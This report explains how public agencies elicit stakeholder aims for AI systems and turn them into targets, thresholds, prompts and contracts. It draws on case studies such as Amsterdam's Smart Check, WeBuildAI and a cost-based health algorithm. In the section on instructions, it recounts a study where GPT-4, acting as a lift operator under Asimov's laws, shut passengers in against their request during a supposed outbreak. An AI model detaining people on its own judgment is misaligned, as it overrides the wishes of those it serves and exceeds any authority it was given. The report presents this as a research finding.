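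### Which failures could better questions have prevented?

Better elicitation would probably have helped most in Queensland and London. Queensland's pay rules already existed, and payroll staff could have tested a list of them against old payslips. London's crews could have explained, or shown an observer, that the computer would not always have their correct location. Even so, Queensland's officials ignored warnings they already had, and London's untested software would still have crashed on 4 November.

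Better questions might have prevented some of the 400 problems that FBI staff found when they worked through imaginary cases in the Virtual Case File, and might have led to a more useful trial. Writing and agreeing acceptance criteria would have forced officials to say what they expected to see and shortened the dispute with SAIC. None of this would have fixed the servers or stopped chief information officers from leaving. The project might have ended earlier and more cheaply, but there is no good reason to think better workshops alone would have saved it.

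Interviews and workshops would have helped least with the NHS programme, because the main difficulty was a conflict between national and local aims. An analyst could have described that conflict in 2002 and asked ministers to resolve it before they signed contracts worth billions of pounds. This advice would have been valuable, but ministers determined to move quickly could have ignored it.

Poor elicitation therefore contributed to all four of these failures, but was probably not enough to cause any of them alone. It did most damage when the missing knowledge was factual and the people who had it were easy to find. In the invented benefits office, the officers who will use the model are down the corridor. Before the director signs a contract, the analyst could ask them to run 20 old applications through the proposed process and note every point where they would have to break its rules. The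 director should also name someone who has the authority to delay the launch if the results are bad.

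## Who is asked, and does asking them change the system?

In a benefits office, an analyst can easily ask officers to try out a new process because they work in the building. Claimants are harder to reach, and some may hesitate to criticise an office whose decisions affect whether they can pay the rent. If the analyst leaves claimants out, the specification may still look complete, because nobody in the office will notice what is missing.

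### How the choice of people shapes the objective

Analysts often ask the organisation that hired them to name stakeholders. The director names managers, who name officers, and each tends to suggest people they know and trust. An office can also ask for volunteers, invite groups that advocate for claimants, or draw names at random from its files, much as the organisers of deliberative polls do. Volunteers usually have free time and strong views. Advocacy groups know many cases but may not share every claimant's priorities. A random draw reaches quieter people, although they can decline.

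The choice matters because people in different positions may want different things from the same model. In the benefits office, they might divide like this:

| Stakeholder | What they might want | What they might overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Director, who commissions the model | Less money lost to errors | How officers handle unusual claims |
| Service manager | Short waits and a steady workload | Errors that nobody complains about |
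| Front-line officer | A reason for each flag, and freedom to ignore it | Patterns across thousands of files |
| Auditor | A record of who decided what | What a week's delay does to a household |
| Claimant | The right money on time | Errors in other people's claims |

An analyst who spoke only to the director and the service manager would probably specify a model that predicts overpayments. Claimants might ask for one that predicts any wrong award, including awards that are too low.

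In surveys in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan tested how well other people can judge what welfare claimants want. Claimants were less willing than others to accept AI in welfare decisions. People who did not claim benefits overestimated how much accuracy claimants would give up for a faster decision, even when the researchers paid them for good guesses. According to the Max Planck Society's summary of the research, *Automatically disadvantaged?*, offering a right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change claimants' basic rejection of such systems.

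### Informing, consulting and sharing control

In participatory design, the people who will use a technology or live with its effects share control over its design. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) traces the practice to Scandinavia in the 1960s, where it gave workers a say in planning their jobs and workplaces. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) emphasises that trade unions backed the early projects, so workers had some power that did not depend on their managers' goodwill. It argues that North American researchers later adopted the methods without the politics.

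In 1969 Sherry Arnstein ranked kinds of public involvement on a ladder, by how much power they give people. *CoDesignAI* (2026), a paper about software for urban design, lists the ladder's eight rungs: manipulation, therapy, informing, consultation, placation, partnership, delegated power and citizen control. It notes that practice often stops at informing and consultation.

A benefits office informs claimants if it tells them that it will start using an AI model. It consults them if it asks for their views but remains free to ignore the answers. It shares control if some decisions cannot go ahead without them, for example because they have a veto or a fixed share of the votes. An analyst can find out which of these is happening by asking the director what will happen if the claimants disagree with her. The format of the meeting doesn't settle it, since a workshop could be used for any of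 the three.

Participants too should know whether their input can change the system. After a participatory process with Amsterdam residents, IEAI (2025), an AI ethics institute in Munich, concluded that organisers need clear objectives so that people's expectations match what the process is meant to achieve. Claimants who think they have a veto and later learn that they were only giving advice may well refuse to take part again.

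### Who shapes decisions in American agencies

In *Studying Up Public Sector AI*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people at three American public agencies about how their employers decide whether to build or buy AI. Twelve were agency leaders or worked in research and development, and four were front-line workers or their supervisors.

Leaders and developers often thought that front-line staff distrusted AI because they didn't understand it or feared for their jobs, and tried to "convince" them of its value. The staff instead said that a model needs consistent data, which somebody has to enter and check, and that colleagues who described using the tool as just pushing a button did not understand the work. A leader who relied on the first explanation might have reassured staff about their jobs without addressing the data problem.

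Agencies also tended to ask for their staff's views late in development. Developers had supervisors check whether the factors with the most weight in a model made sense, and had front-line workers try out tools that were nearly finished. One worker said that colleagues ran a tool without really judging it, perhaps because they were short of time, unsure what feedback the developers wanted or afraid of insulting them. Front-line staff wanted an earlier say in what a model should predict and whether they could depart from its advice.

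People outside the agencies had even less influence. Many interviewees said they had very little or no contact with the communities they served and did not know which groups to approach. One researcher had repeatedly warned colleagues that they were choosing outcomes that mattered to the agency rather than to the people it served. In another case, a city councillor noticed that software for rating road conditions favoured wealthy neighbourhoods. The supplier refused to explain the scores because its method was proprietary, so even the city could not find out what objective the software was designed to meet.

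One person's experience could decide whether a system was used. An agency developed a model to score the risk of child maltreatment but never used it because a director objected. The director, who belonged to a minority and had been a teenage parent, wondered how the model would have judged their own family. The manager who told the story thought the model would have given the family a very low risk score. Whether or not the manager was right, the agency heard the objection only because someone with the director's background had the power to stop the project.

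The researchers approached 19 agencies, but only three took part, and contacts at those agencies helped decide whom to interview. The study explains how staff saw these decisions, but the researchers did not follow any system to see whether earlier consultation would have improved it.

The same team tried to start the discussion earlier, before an agency decides whether to build a system. For *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), they worked with seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven front-line decision-makers and 11 community advocates. The participants proposed questions that an agency should discuss at that stage. The guidebook has 132 questions, 52 of them about goals and intended use. One is what evidence there is that the problem exists. Another is what new problems would arise if the tool worked perfectly. In the benefits office, a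 model that found every overpayment might send the investigators more cases than they could settle in five days.

The advocates helped write these questions, but the first version of the guide is for agency staff, so the advocates might not be present when an agency answers them. The four agencies planned to try the guide. The paper shows that participants shaped the guide, but gives no example of an agency that made a different decision because of it.

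### Letting people's models vote

WeBuildAI went further and gave participants a share of control over an algorithm. Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that offers surplus food from shops to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. It is not a public body, but it also has to distribute something people need. Staff chose a recipient for each donation, and one person sometimes handled more than 100 donations a day. 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to spread the food more fairly without making volunteers drive too far.

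The researchers recruited 23 participants: three staff, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple) and six donors. All except the staff had answered an email to the charity's contacts, and almost everyone was white. Nobody who ate the food took part because, Lee and colleagues explain, the charity had no contact details for them and they generally knew nothing about how the food arrived. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The surveys by Dong and colleagues are a reason for caution about this kind of substitute, although someone who works in a food pantry probably understands its clients better than a member of the public would.

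The process had four steps:

1. Each participant chose between two invented recipients 40 to 50 times, using facts such as travel time, the poverty rate and the date of the last donation. A program estimated how much weight the participant gave each fact, much as McFadden did with freeway routes.
2. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and compared them with the program's model. Ten decided that the program's model represented them better, and five preferred their own rules.
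3. For each donation, every participant's model ranked all the possible recipients. A recipient got no points for last place, one for second-to-last and so on, and the program added up the points.
4. A member of staff saw the 12 recipients with the most points and made the final choice.

Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. There were only three staff, so each one's model counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. The researchers chose which facts the models could use, based on an earlier study of the same charity, so participants controlled the trade-offs only among those facts.

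The exercise corrected some assumptions, such as the staff's belief that volunteers cared most about short drives. Some volunteers gave recipients' needs just as much weight. The method could also influence the answer. One staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules but shorter journeys when she compared individual cases. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she thought it more realistic.

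*WeBuildAI* then compared the algorithm's choices with those of staff on 1,760 past donations. The half of recipients that received the least got about 20% of the donations under the algorithm, compared with about 5% under staff. The algorithm also sent food to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median distance fell slightly, from 6.15 to 5.5 miles.

These are good results, but they come from a simulation. The charity had not yet used the algorithm, and *The urban right to AI* (2026), a review of participatory projects, still lists the outcome as a prototype. There was also no comparison with an algorithm that staff had designed by themselves. The old distribution was uneven partly because busy staff tended to remember recipients they had recently helped, so any program that considered the full list might have done better. Participation clearly changed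 the design, but nobody knows how much of the improvement came from it.

### The council that told Amsterdam to stop

Amsterdam consulted widely about Smart Check, its model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city's data protection officer, a city commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. It did not win approval from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives.

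City staff first presented the model to the council in late 2021, about two years after the design work began. They explained its purpose, the data it used and their tests for bias, and held two more meetings. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. The project's page on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, lists three objections. The council thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of risk. It considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate when irregularities were rare. It also objected to the city using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

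The developers responded to the first objection by removing age and some other variables. They also took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. But the city went ahead with the pilot, and the Participation Council had no further part in the work. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported Smart Check because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. If no version of the model would have satisfied the council, an analyst could instead conclude that its requirement was that the city should not build one.

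Many requirements exercises would have no way to record a respondent's view that the system should not be built. In a goal model, for instance, "do not use age" fits easily as a constraint, but "do not build this" contradicts the top-level goal. The analyst may then record the constraint and dismiss the objection to the system as a bad attitude.

Accounts of the pilot's results differ. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, whose article appears on the Pulitzer Center's website, obtained versions of the model and data on the pilot. They found that the model flagged more applications than caseworkers did, although the city had wanted fewer, and was no better at picking the ones that needed a closer look. In the evaluation described on the city's page, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. The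 reporters' account deserves more weight because they had the data and explained how they used them. In both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination, so removing the variables had not achieved what the council wanted.

The Participation Council's advice may have influenced the decision to end the project, but this is hard to establish. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official who stopped it, said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with such a biased algorithm. The city's own tests would have given him that reason even without the council's advice. The elected city council discussed the results in detail and agreed with his decision the following April.

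If the city had followed the advice in March 2022, it would have stopped 20 months earlier and saved part of the roughly €535,000 it spent. But it might not have learned that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, which the team found when it tested them for bias while developing the model. Amsterdam has since gone back to relying on caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said that her group had always called the existing process discriminatory too.

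### What official records keep

Pandey and Saxena studied what happens to public input once officials write it down. They examined 22 documents, including contracts, evaluations, laws and statements by community groups, about AI and surveillance in three American places. They looked at whose words each document quoted, how it described people's contributions and what it left out.

| Place and system | What people said | What changed | What is known about results |
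|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County: risk scores for families after calls to a child welfare hotline | In separate research, affected families objected to treating poverty as a sign of risk | The official documents mention no response | The scores alone would have produced a 20% racial disparity in the cases selected; staff reduced it to 9% |
| Detroit: facial recognition for police | Residents told the city council that police were using a racially biased technology on Black people | The council still renewed the contract in 2020, then required a hearing and a vote on new surveillance tools, with an exception for emergencies | The documents do not measure whether policing improved |
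| Oakland: surveillance equipment | Campaigners wanted civilian oversight of what the city bought | The city council must hear from a privacy commission and find that benefits outweigh costs before it approves a tool | A lawsuit alleged that officials had withheld documents from the commission |

Allegheny County's public account lists six meetings about its model but not what anyone said at them. The "external stakeholders" at the early meetings were mostly professionals, such as service providers, foundation staff and a family court judge. In the documents, families appear only as people whose data the model uses. Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies need evidence of participation that they can count and audit, so they tend to record attendance and suggestions but not demands to abandon a system. They call this the "legibility trap".

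Pandey and Saxena's evidence is good at showing what an auditor or a later official could learn from the files. It is weaker on what happened in the discussions themselves, because an official might have taken an objection seriously without writing it down. Their theory is also hard to disprove. Oakland's law gives the public more power than the other two places do, but they interpret its troubles as another example of the same trap.

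Amsterdam is a partial counterexample, since the city published the Participation Council's advice to stop. But on its project page, the city also describes citizen participation as crucial to the model's development and emphasises the variables that developers removed. A hurried reader could easily think the council had helped improve a system it had asked the city to abandon.

### Does consultation lend approval to settled decisions?

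In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people to make a project look legitimate but gives them little power over it. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), by Fernando Delgado and colleagues, found that participatory AI has no shared principles, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account for doing it badly. According to Pandey and Saxena, this survey covered more than 80 papers and found that most projects only consulted people.

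Allegheny County fits this criticism quite well, because it presents the number of meetings as evidence of engagement in its documents. Amsterdam fits it less well. The city consulted claimants' representatives after years of work and carried on when they refused. But the Participation Council could meet by itself and issue a formal opinion, so it left a written objection that critics and journalists could use. Individual claimants at a workshop, with a facilitator writing up their comments, could not have withheld their approval so clearly.

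Defenders of limited consultation reply that it still finds mistakes. Data & Society's (2026) toolkit for assessing the effects of AI recommends involving communities before a system goes into use, but sees some value in starting late because people learn about the technology and can take part more fully next time. The cases support a modest version of the defenders' reply. The Participation Council identified variables that the developers agreed to drop, and American front-line workers knew about data problems that their leaders had overlooked. However, correcting mistakes in a project that people reject can also make the project easier to defend. For example, Amsterdam could describe Smart Check as fairer because of advice from the Participation Council, which wanted the system scrapped.

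A second reply is that elected politicians should decide, since an advisory panel represents only some of the people affected by the result. Other residents pay for the benefits system and may reasonably want the city to look for errors. In Detroit, the city council heard the objections to facial recognition, and one member defended the technology by citing the wishes of crime victims. Pandey and Saxena count the council's vote as a failure to respond to a complaint about racism. Someone who believes in representative government could accept that the debate was poor and still think the decision belonged to the council.

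Elected politicians often don't get to decide in time. Detroit signed its first contract for facial recognition in 2017 without the council's approval, and Amsterdam's councillors learned of Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to start. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) cites Dutch research which found that data professionals had too much discretion over matters central to a public body's mandate. Anyone who wants politicians to make these choices therefore has a reason to want them to hear claimants' objections early, including objections to having the system at all.

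The legal power to object is also of little use without the means to exercise it. Oakland's privacy commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff to get information out of city departments. *The urban right to AI* notes that many participatory projects depend on training, facilitation, translation and steady pay. Lee and colleagues paid participants $10 an hour, but eight of the 23 still could not complete every session because their schedules or jobs changed.

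The director of the benefits office could pay a dozen claimants to discuss the proposal with an adviser of their own before she signs a contract. They would first discuss whether the office should build the model at all. She would send their answer to the city council in their own words, along with her reply. If the claimants said no and the councillors went ahead anyway, the analyst could still ask the claimants what safeguards they wanted, but should not record their help as consent.

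## How do stated aims become targets, thresholds and written instructions?

Suppose the councillors listen to the claimants and approve the benefits office's model with safeguards. The analyst now has a confirmed list of aims, beginning with the officer's wish to find overpayments before they become debts. A developer can't train a model on that aim as written, and a language model could interpret it in several ways. Someone has to turn it into numbers, instructions and contract clauses, and its meaning can change at each step.

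### Choosing what to predict

A machine-learning model learns to predict a *target variable*, a measurable quantity that someone has recorded for past cases. The office's files have no column for "overpayment that will become a debt", so the developer needs a stand-in, or proxy. Each of these would produce a different model:

| Possible target variable | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| An officer recorded any error | A trivial slip counts as much as a large overpayment |
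| The office reduced the award after a check | Families who receive too little disappear |
| The family owed the office more than €200 a year later | An overpayment that an officer caught in time looks like a safe application |
| A check changed the award by at least €50 a month, up or down | Nobody knows the outcome for applications that officers never checked |

The €200 debt is the target closest to the officer's own words, but using it would train the model to treat the applications she handled best as ones that had never needed her attention.

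Developers often make such choices under pressure from the data they happen to have. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe a case from business, which one of them observed during six months with an American company's data science team. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, and the meaning of the word changed as the project went on:

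1. Staff had several ideas of quality, but agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different rules, so a good lead became someone whom a particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, which left too little data to predict them.
3. CarCorp had approximate credit scores for about 10% of its leads. Market research suggested that dealers were much more likely to approve people with scores above 500, so a good lead became someone with a score above 500.
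4. Many of the recorded scores fell in a band from 476 to 525, on both sides of the line. The data scientist's models could barely separate them better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project.

Each step was a sensible response to a shortage of data. By the end, a business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling one low credit score from another, and the team was no longer asking what made a lead good. Passi and Barocas chose this project because the changes were unusually easy to see, though they noticed similar changes in other projects. In a public body, the interview notes might still refer to quality years after the model had started predicting something else. An analyst can guard against this by writing down each substitution and asking the person who stated the aim whether they accept it.

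In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) adapt tests from the social sciences for judging a proposed measure. They use the word "construct" for an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as need or teaching ability. A measure of a construct is reliable if it gives similar results for similar cases, and valid to the extent that it captures the construct and not something else.

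Reliability is the easier of the two to check. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness based on pupils' test results, and 96 the following year. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Jacobs and Wallach also think the designers of Universal Credit might have found the fault in its monthly assessment periods by checking whether a claimant's measured income depended on the day the period began.

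Validity takes more judgement. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, counts someone as reoffending if police arrest them again within two years. This misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. COMPAS would probably agree well with another tool based on arrests, but only because both have the same flaw. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it tested its model against errors recorded by the investigators whose files it had used to train the model.

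Some disputes about measures are really disputes about aims. If the finance manager wants to count only overpayments and a claimants' adviser wants to count underpayments too, more data will not show which measure of "error" is better. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such questions openly as questions of value, because putting them in mathematical terms makes them harder for those affected to follow.

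### When health need became health cost

A widely used American health algorithm had a serious fault of this kind. Hospitals and insurers ran programmes that gave patients with complex needs extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. These programmes had too few places for everyone, so they used the algorithm to score patients by expected need, but its developers had built it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year.

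Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (reprinted in full in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

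The algorithm did not use race. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

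A routine test of the algorithm would have found little wrong, because it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The researchers found the fault only when they compared the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results.

They then trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only the target variable. The table describes the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

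| Target variable | Share who were Black | Their share of all patients' costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding patients who were both ill and expensive, and a developer could have defended any of them. However, the share of Black patients among those identified was nearly twice as high with one model as with another.

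Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random from among patients with similar scores. A benefits office that relies on its officers to overrule a badly chosen target can expect a similarly small correction.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Together they then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

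Predicting cost was an understandable choice, since saving money was one of the programme's purposes and hospitals had good records of it. Interviewers might have found the difference between need and cost if they had asked nurses which patients were very ill but rarely came in. For each proposed target, an analyst in the benefits office could similarly ask officers which people have the problem the office cares about but would never show up in the data used for that target.

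### How bad is each mistake?

Even with a good target variable, someone must choose the score at which an officer checks an application. Suppose the model estimates the probability *p* that an application contains an error. Let c1 be the loss from checking a correct application, including the officer's time and the household's wait, and c2 the loss from missing an error.

If the officer checks the application, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c1, because the check does harm only if the application is correct. If she lets it through, the expected cost is p × c2. She should therefore check it when

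p × c2 > (1 − p) × c1

Adding p × c1 to both sides gives p × (c1 + c2) > c1, so the rule is to check when

p > c1 / (c1 + c2)

Suppose the finance manager thinks that missing an error is 4 times as bad as a needless check. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If the service manager thinks it is only 1.5 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 0.4. To see what this disagreement means in practice, suppose the model sorts the year's 10,000 applications like this:

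| Probability of an error | Applications | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,000 | 140 |
| 10% | 1,500 | 150 |
| 30% | 900 | 270 |
| 50% | 600 | 300 |

With the finance manager's threshold, officers check 1,500 applications and find 570 errors, but delay 930 households whose applications are correct. With the service manager's threshold, they check 600 applications and find 300 errors, but delay 300 such households. Both managers accept the same predictions. They disagree about whether catching another 270 errors is worth delaying another 630 households with correct applications, and better data would not settle that disagreement.

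An analyst can ask in ordinary language how bad a missed error is compared with a needless check: "How many correct applications would you check to catch one more error?" If nobody asks, the developer may leave the threshold at 0.5, a common software default that is right only if the two are equally bad.

The formula assumes that a check always finds the error, that all errors are equally serious and that the probabilities are accurate. The office could relax the second assumption by using a lower threshold for large awards, where a mistake would leave a family with a bigger debt. But if the probabilities are wrong, the threshold no longer reflects the trade-off the managers agreed to.

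A fixed number of checks would set the cut-off instead. In the package the director proposed earlier, officers check the 600 applications with the highest scores. They would reach only the 50% group, however strongly the finance manager felt about errors. If errors doubled the following year, they would still check 600. But the ratio could help the director decide whether to hire more officers. Checking the 30% group as well would mean about 2.3 needless checks for each error found, which the finance manager would accept and the service manager would not.

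### Weighing more than two aims

The office may also have to choose between models that differ in several ways at once. In *swing weighting*, the analyst first lists the worst and best result that any of the available options would produce on each aim. A manager then imagines an option with the worst result on everything, picks the one improvement they would most like to make, and gives it 100 points. They score the other improvements in comparison:

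| Improvement | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Missed errors fall from 500 to 300 a year | 100 | 0.5 |
| The average wait falls from 10 days to 4 | 60 | 0.3 |
| The gap between groups in needless checks falls from 5 percentage points to 1 | 40 | 0.2 |

The weights are the points divided by their total of 200. Avoiding one missed error is worth half a point and shortening the average wait by one day is worth 10, which implies that the manager would accept 20 more missed errors a year to shorten the average wait by one day. The analyst should read this trade-off back to the manager, because a manager who is happy with the points may be shocked by what they imply.

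People using this method weigh specific amounts, but they often pay too little attention to them. In experiments published in 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes. If the best available wait were 7 days instead of 4, the improvement would be half as large and should earn about 30 points. A manager who still gave it 60 would unintentionally double the implied value of a day.

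The weights also depend on how the analyst divides up the aims. Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported in 1988 that splitting an aim into parts tends to increase its total weight. Listing overpayments and underpayments separately would probably make errors count for more, and separating the wait for a decision from the wait for money would probably do the same for speed. People also tend to spread points too evenly. The analyst can repeat the exercise with a different list, or compare the results with weights inferred from past decisions. Large discrepancies are a reason to go back to the manager before choosing a model.

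If the law limits the gap between groups, the analyst should first discard any model that exceeds it.

### Instructions for a language model

With a large language model, the office can write down what it wants instead of choosing a target variable. Developers usually put this in a *system prompt*, a standing text that the model receives before any request from a user. It may include the office's policy and a few worked examples. If the model works as an agent that can send letters or update files by itself, developers also decide which actions it may take without approval.

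Policies, examples and permissions express aims differently. A policy covers many cases but relies on words that need interpretation, such as "significant". An example is precise about one case but leaves the model to work out which features of that case matter. Permissions are the bluntest of the three, but an agent that cannot send letters will not send a harmful one, even if it has misread everything else.

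Suppose the prompt tells an agent to write to claimants whose documents are missing and to be considerate to vulnerable people. The agent might word its letter to the woman who fled a violent partner considerately, but still send it to her old address. The officer's exception needs a more specific rule: if anything in the file mentions violence, threats or a sudden move, do not write, and pass the case to an officer the same day.

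Models fill such gaps from their training, sometimes in unexpected ways. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4, now an old model, that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These forbid a robot to let people come to harm and require it to obey orders unless that would cause harm. After passengers mentioned a deadly virus and a lockdown, a couple asked for the lobby. The model shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It later let them out, reasoning that holding them any longer would do more harm than good. The rules did not forbid detaining passengers, though a public agency would never have given a lift operator that power.

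A model's behavior depends on its developer's rules as well as the office's prompt. Developers train their models to follow general rules, and some publish them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks its rules by authority, and some take precedence over anything a customer writes. An office that buys such a model therefore accepts many decisions its staff never discussed.

### When instructions are vague or conflict

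Several studies have tested how well these published rules work. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared the responses of 12 models to more than 300,000 generated requests that set two reasonable values against each other. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

The researchers then had three other models judge whether the responses of five OpenAI models complied with the *Model Spec*. The judges found that none of the responses complied in 0.7% of the cases where the five models' responses differed least, and in 9.7% of the cases where they differed most. Some of these cases involved conflicting rules, such as assuming that users have good intentions and withholding information that could be dangerous.

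The judges often disagreed too, although they had read the same document, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 out of a possible 1. In one case, a parent had asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the course because it contained nothing false, while another thought that leaving out established science broke the rule on accuracy. A benefits office would face the same question if a model wrote a factually correct letter that didn't mention the right to appeal.

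In another case, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence. All five models declined to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The judges considered all the responses compliant. The rules set requirements for what the models must not do but included little in the way of an objective for telling a good response from a poor one.

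Zhang and colleagues deliberately wrote difficult requests, so their percentages don't describe everyday use. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that models may disagree because their developers trained them differently, even if the rules are clear. And if all the models resolve a contradiction in the same way, comparing their responses won't reveal it.

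Xie and colleagues therefore looked for conflicts in the text of the *Model Spec* itself. They split it into 405 rules, grouped those on related subjects and had a language model look for pairs that no single response could satisfy. The model had to describe a specific situation in which both rules applied, and show that nothing else in the document resolved the conflict. It reported 13 conflicts, of which the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks for explanatory comments on code that contains a mistake, and wants only the code back. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, and another requires code that runs.

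OpenAI's staff responded positively to the five reports. Nobody knows how many conflicts the method missed, but it cost about $11 per confirmed conflict, so a public body could afford to try it on its own instructions. An office might find, for instance, that it had told an agent to answer every application within five days but also never to write to an address that might be unsafe.

A policy can also conflict with the examples beside it. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models two descriptions of a mathematical rule that led to different answers, and recorded which description the models followed. They varied the order and content of the descriptions so that only the format could explain the results. Among responses that matched one of the two descriptions, 87% followed a formal rule over one in plain language, and 78% followed plain language over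 examples.

Individual models differed widely from the averages. When plain language conflicted with examples, GPT-5.4-nano followed the examples 56% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B only 3%. Within each model family, more capable versions tended to follow examples more often. Suppose the benefits office's policy sets a savings limit of €7,000, but its sample decisions include one in which an officer sensibly allowed €7,400. If the results carry over from mathematics, one model would mostly enforce the limit and another might copy the officer, so the office could change its policy by accident when it switched models.

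He and colleagues suggest borrowing from the law, which has long had to deal with ambiguous rules. They tried revising rules until a panel of models interpreted them more consistently, and they also tried giving the models instructions on how to interpret them. Both methods increased agreement across 5,000 scenarios drawn from real conversations. Checking for agreement helps find loose wording, but a rule that everyone reads the same way may still be a bad one, as Universal Credit's rule on monthly earnings was, even though a computer could apply it without ambiguity. The office should therefore record the purpose of each instruction next to it. Later readers could then consult that purpose, as courts consult the history of a statute, to tell when the wording fails to serve it.

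### Rules written by the public

*Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that if the text leaves these conflicts unresolved, annotators and training algorithms have to choose between competing principles, which gives them a lot of discretion. Some developers have asked the public instead.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a language model. According to He and colleagues, the participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. The organisers kept statements that had enough support within the different groups and rewrote them as comparisons ("choose the response that is more X"), because the training method, Constitutional AI, has a model compare pairs of responses against written principles.

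In 2024, Saffron Huang and colleagues reported that a model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own. The two did about equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, the publicly trained model tended to reframe the question positively rather than refuse. Public input can therefore change a model's behaviour without making it less capable, although the way the organisers selected and reworded the principles may explain part of the difference.

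Voting did not eliminate incompatible aims. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. He et al. also think many of the proposals were too vague to work as rules. For example, a principle that favours the "most acceptable" response does not specify who should find it acceptable, so the result depends on how the model interprets it.

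OpenAI took a different approach in its collective alignment project. It reported in 2025 that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible responses to sensitive questions and compared their preferences with its *Model Spec*. Their preferences mostly matched the document, and the company changed some passages where they did not. Reacting to specific responses is easier than drafting principles, but revising the document is only the first step towards changing how a model behaves.

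Neither project could authorise a city to treat its claimants in a particular way. A benefits office could still use similar methods on a small scale by asking claimants to rank several versions of the letter telling them about a check.

### What a contract can require

Most American public bodies buy their AI systems from private suppliers, so they also have to write their aims into a tender. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that buyers often let the supplier decide how staff will work with a system. They propose turning each ethical principle into a requirement and then into a clause. A clause can set a minimum that every bidder must meet, a criterion for comparing bids, or a condition that the system must meet before the buyer accepts it.

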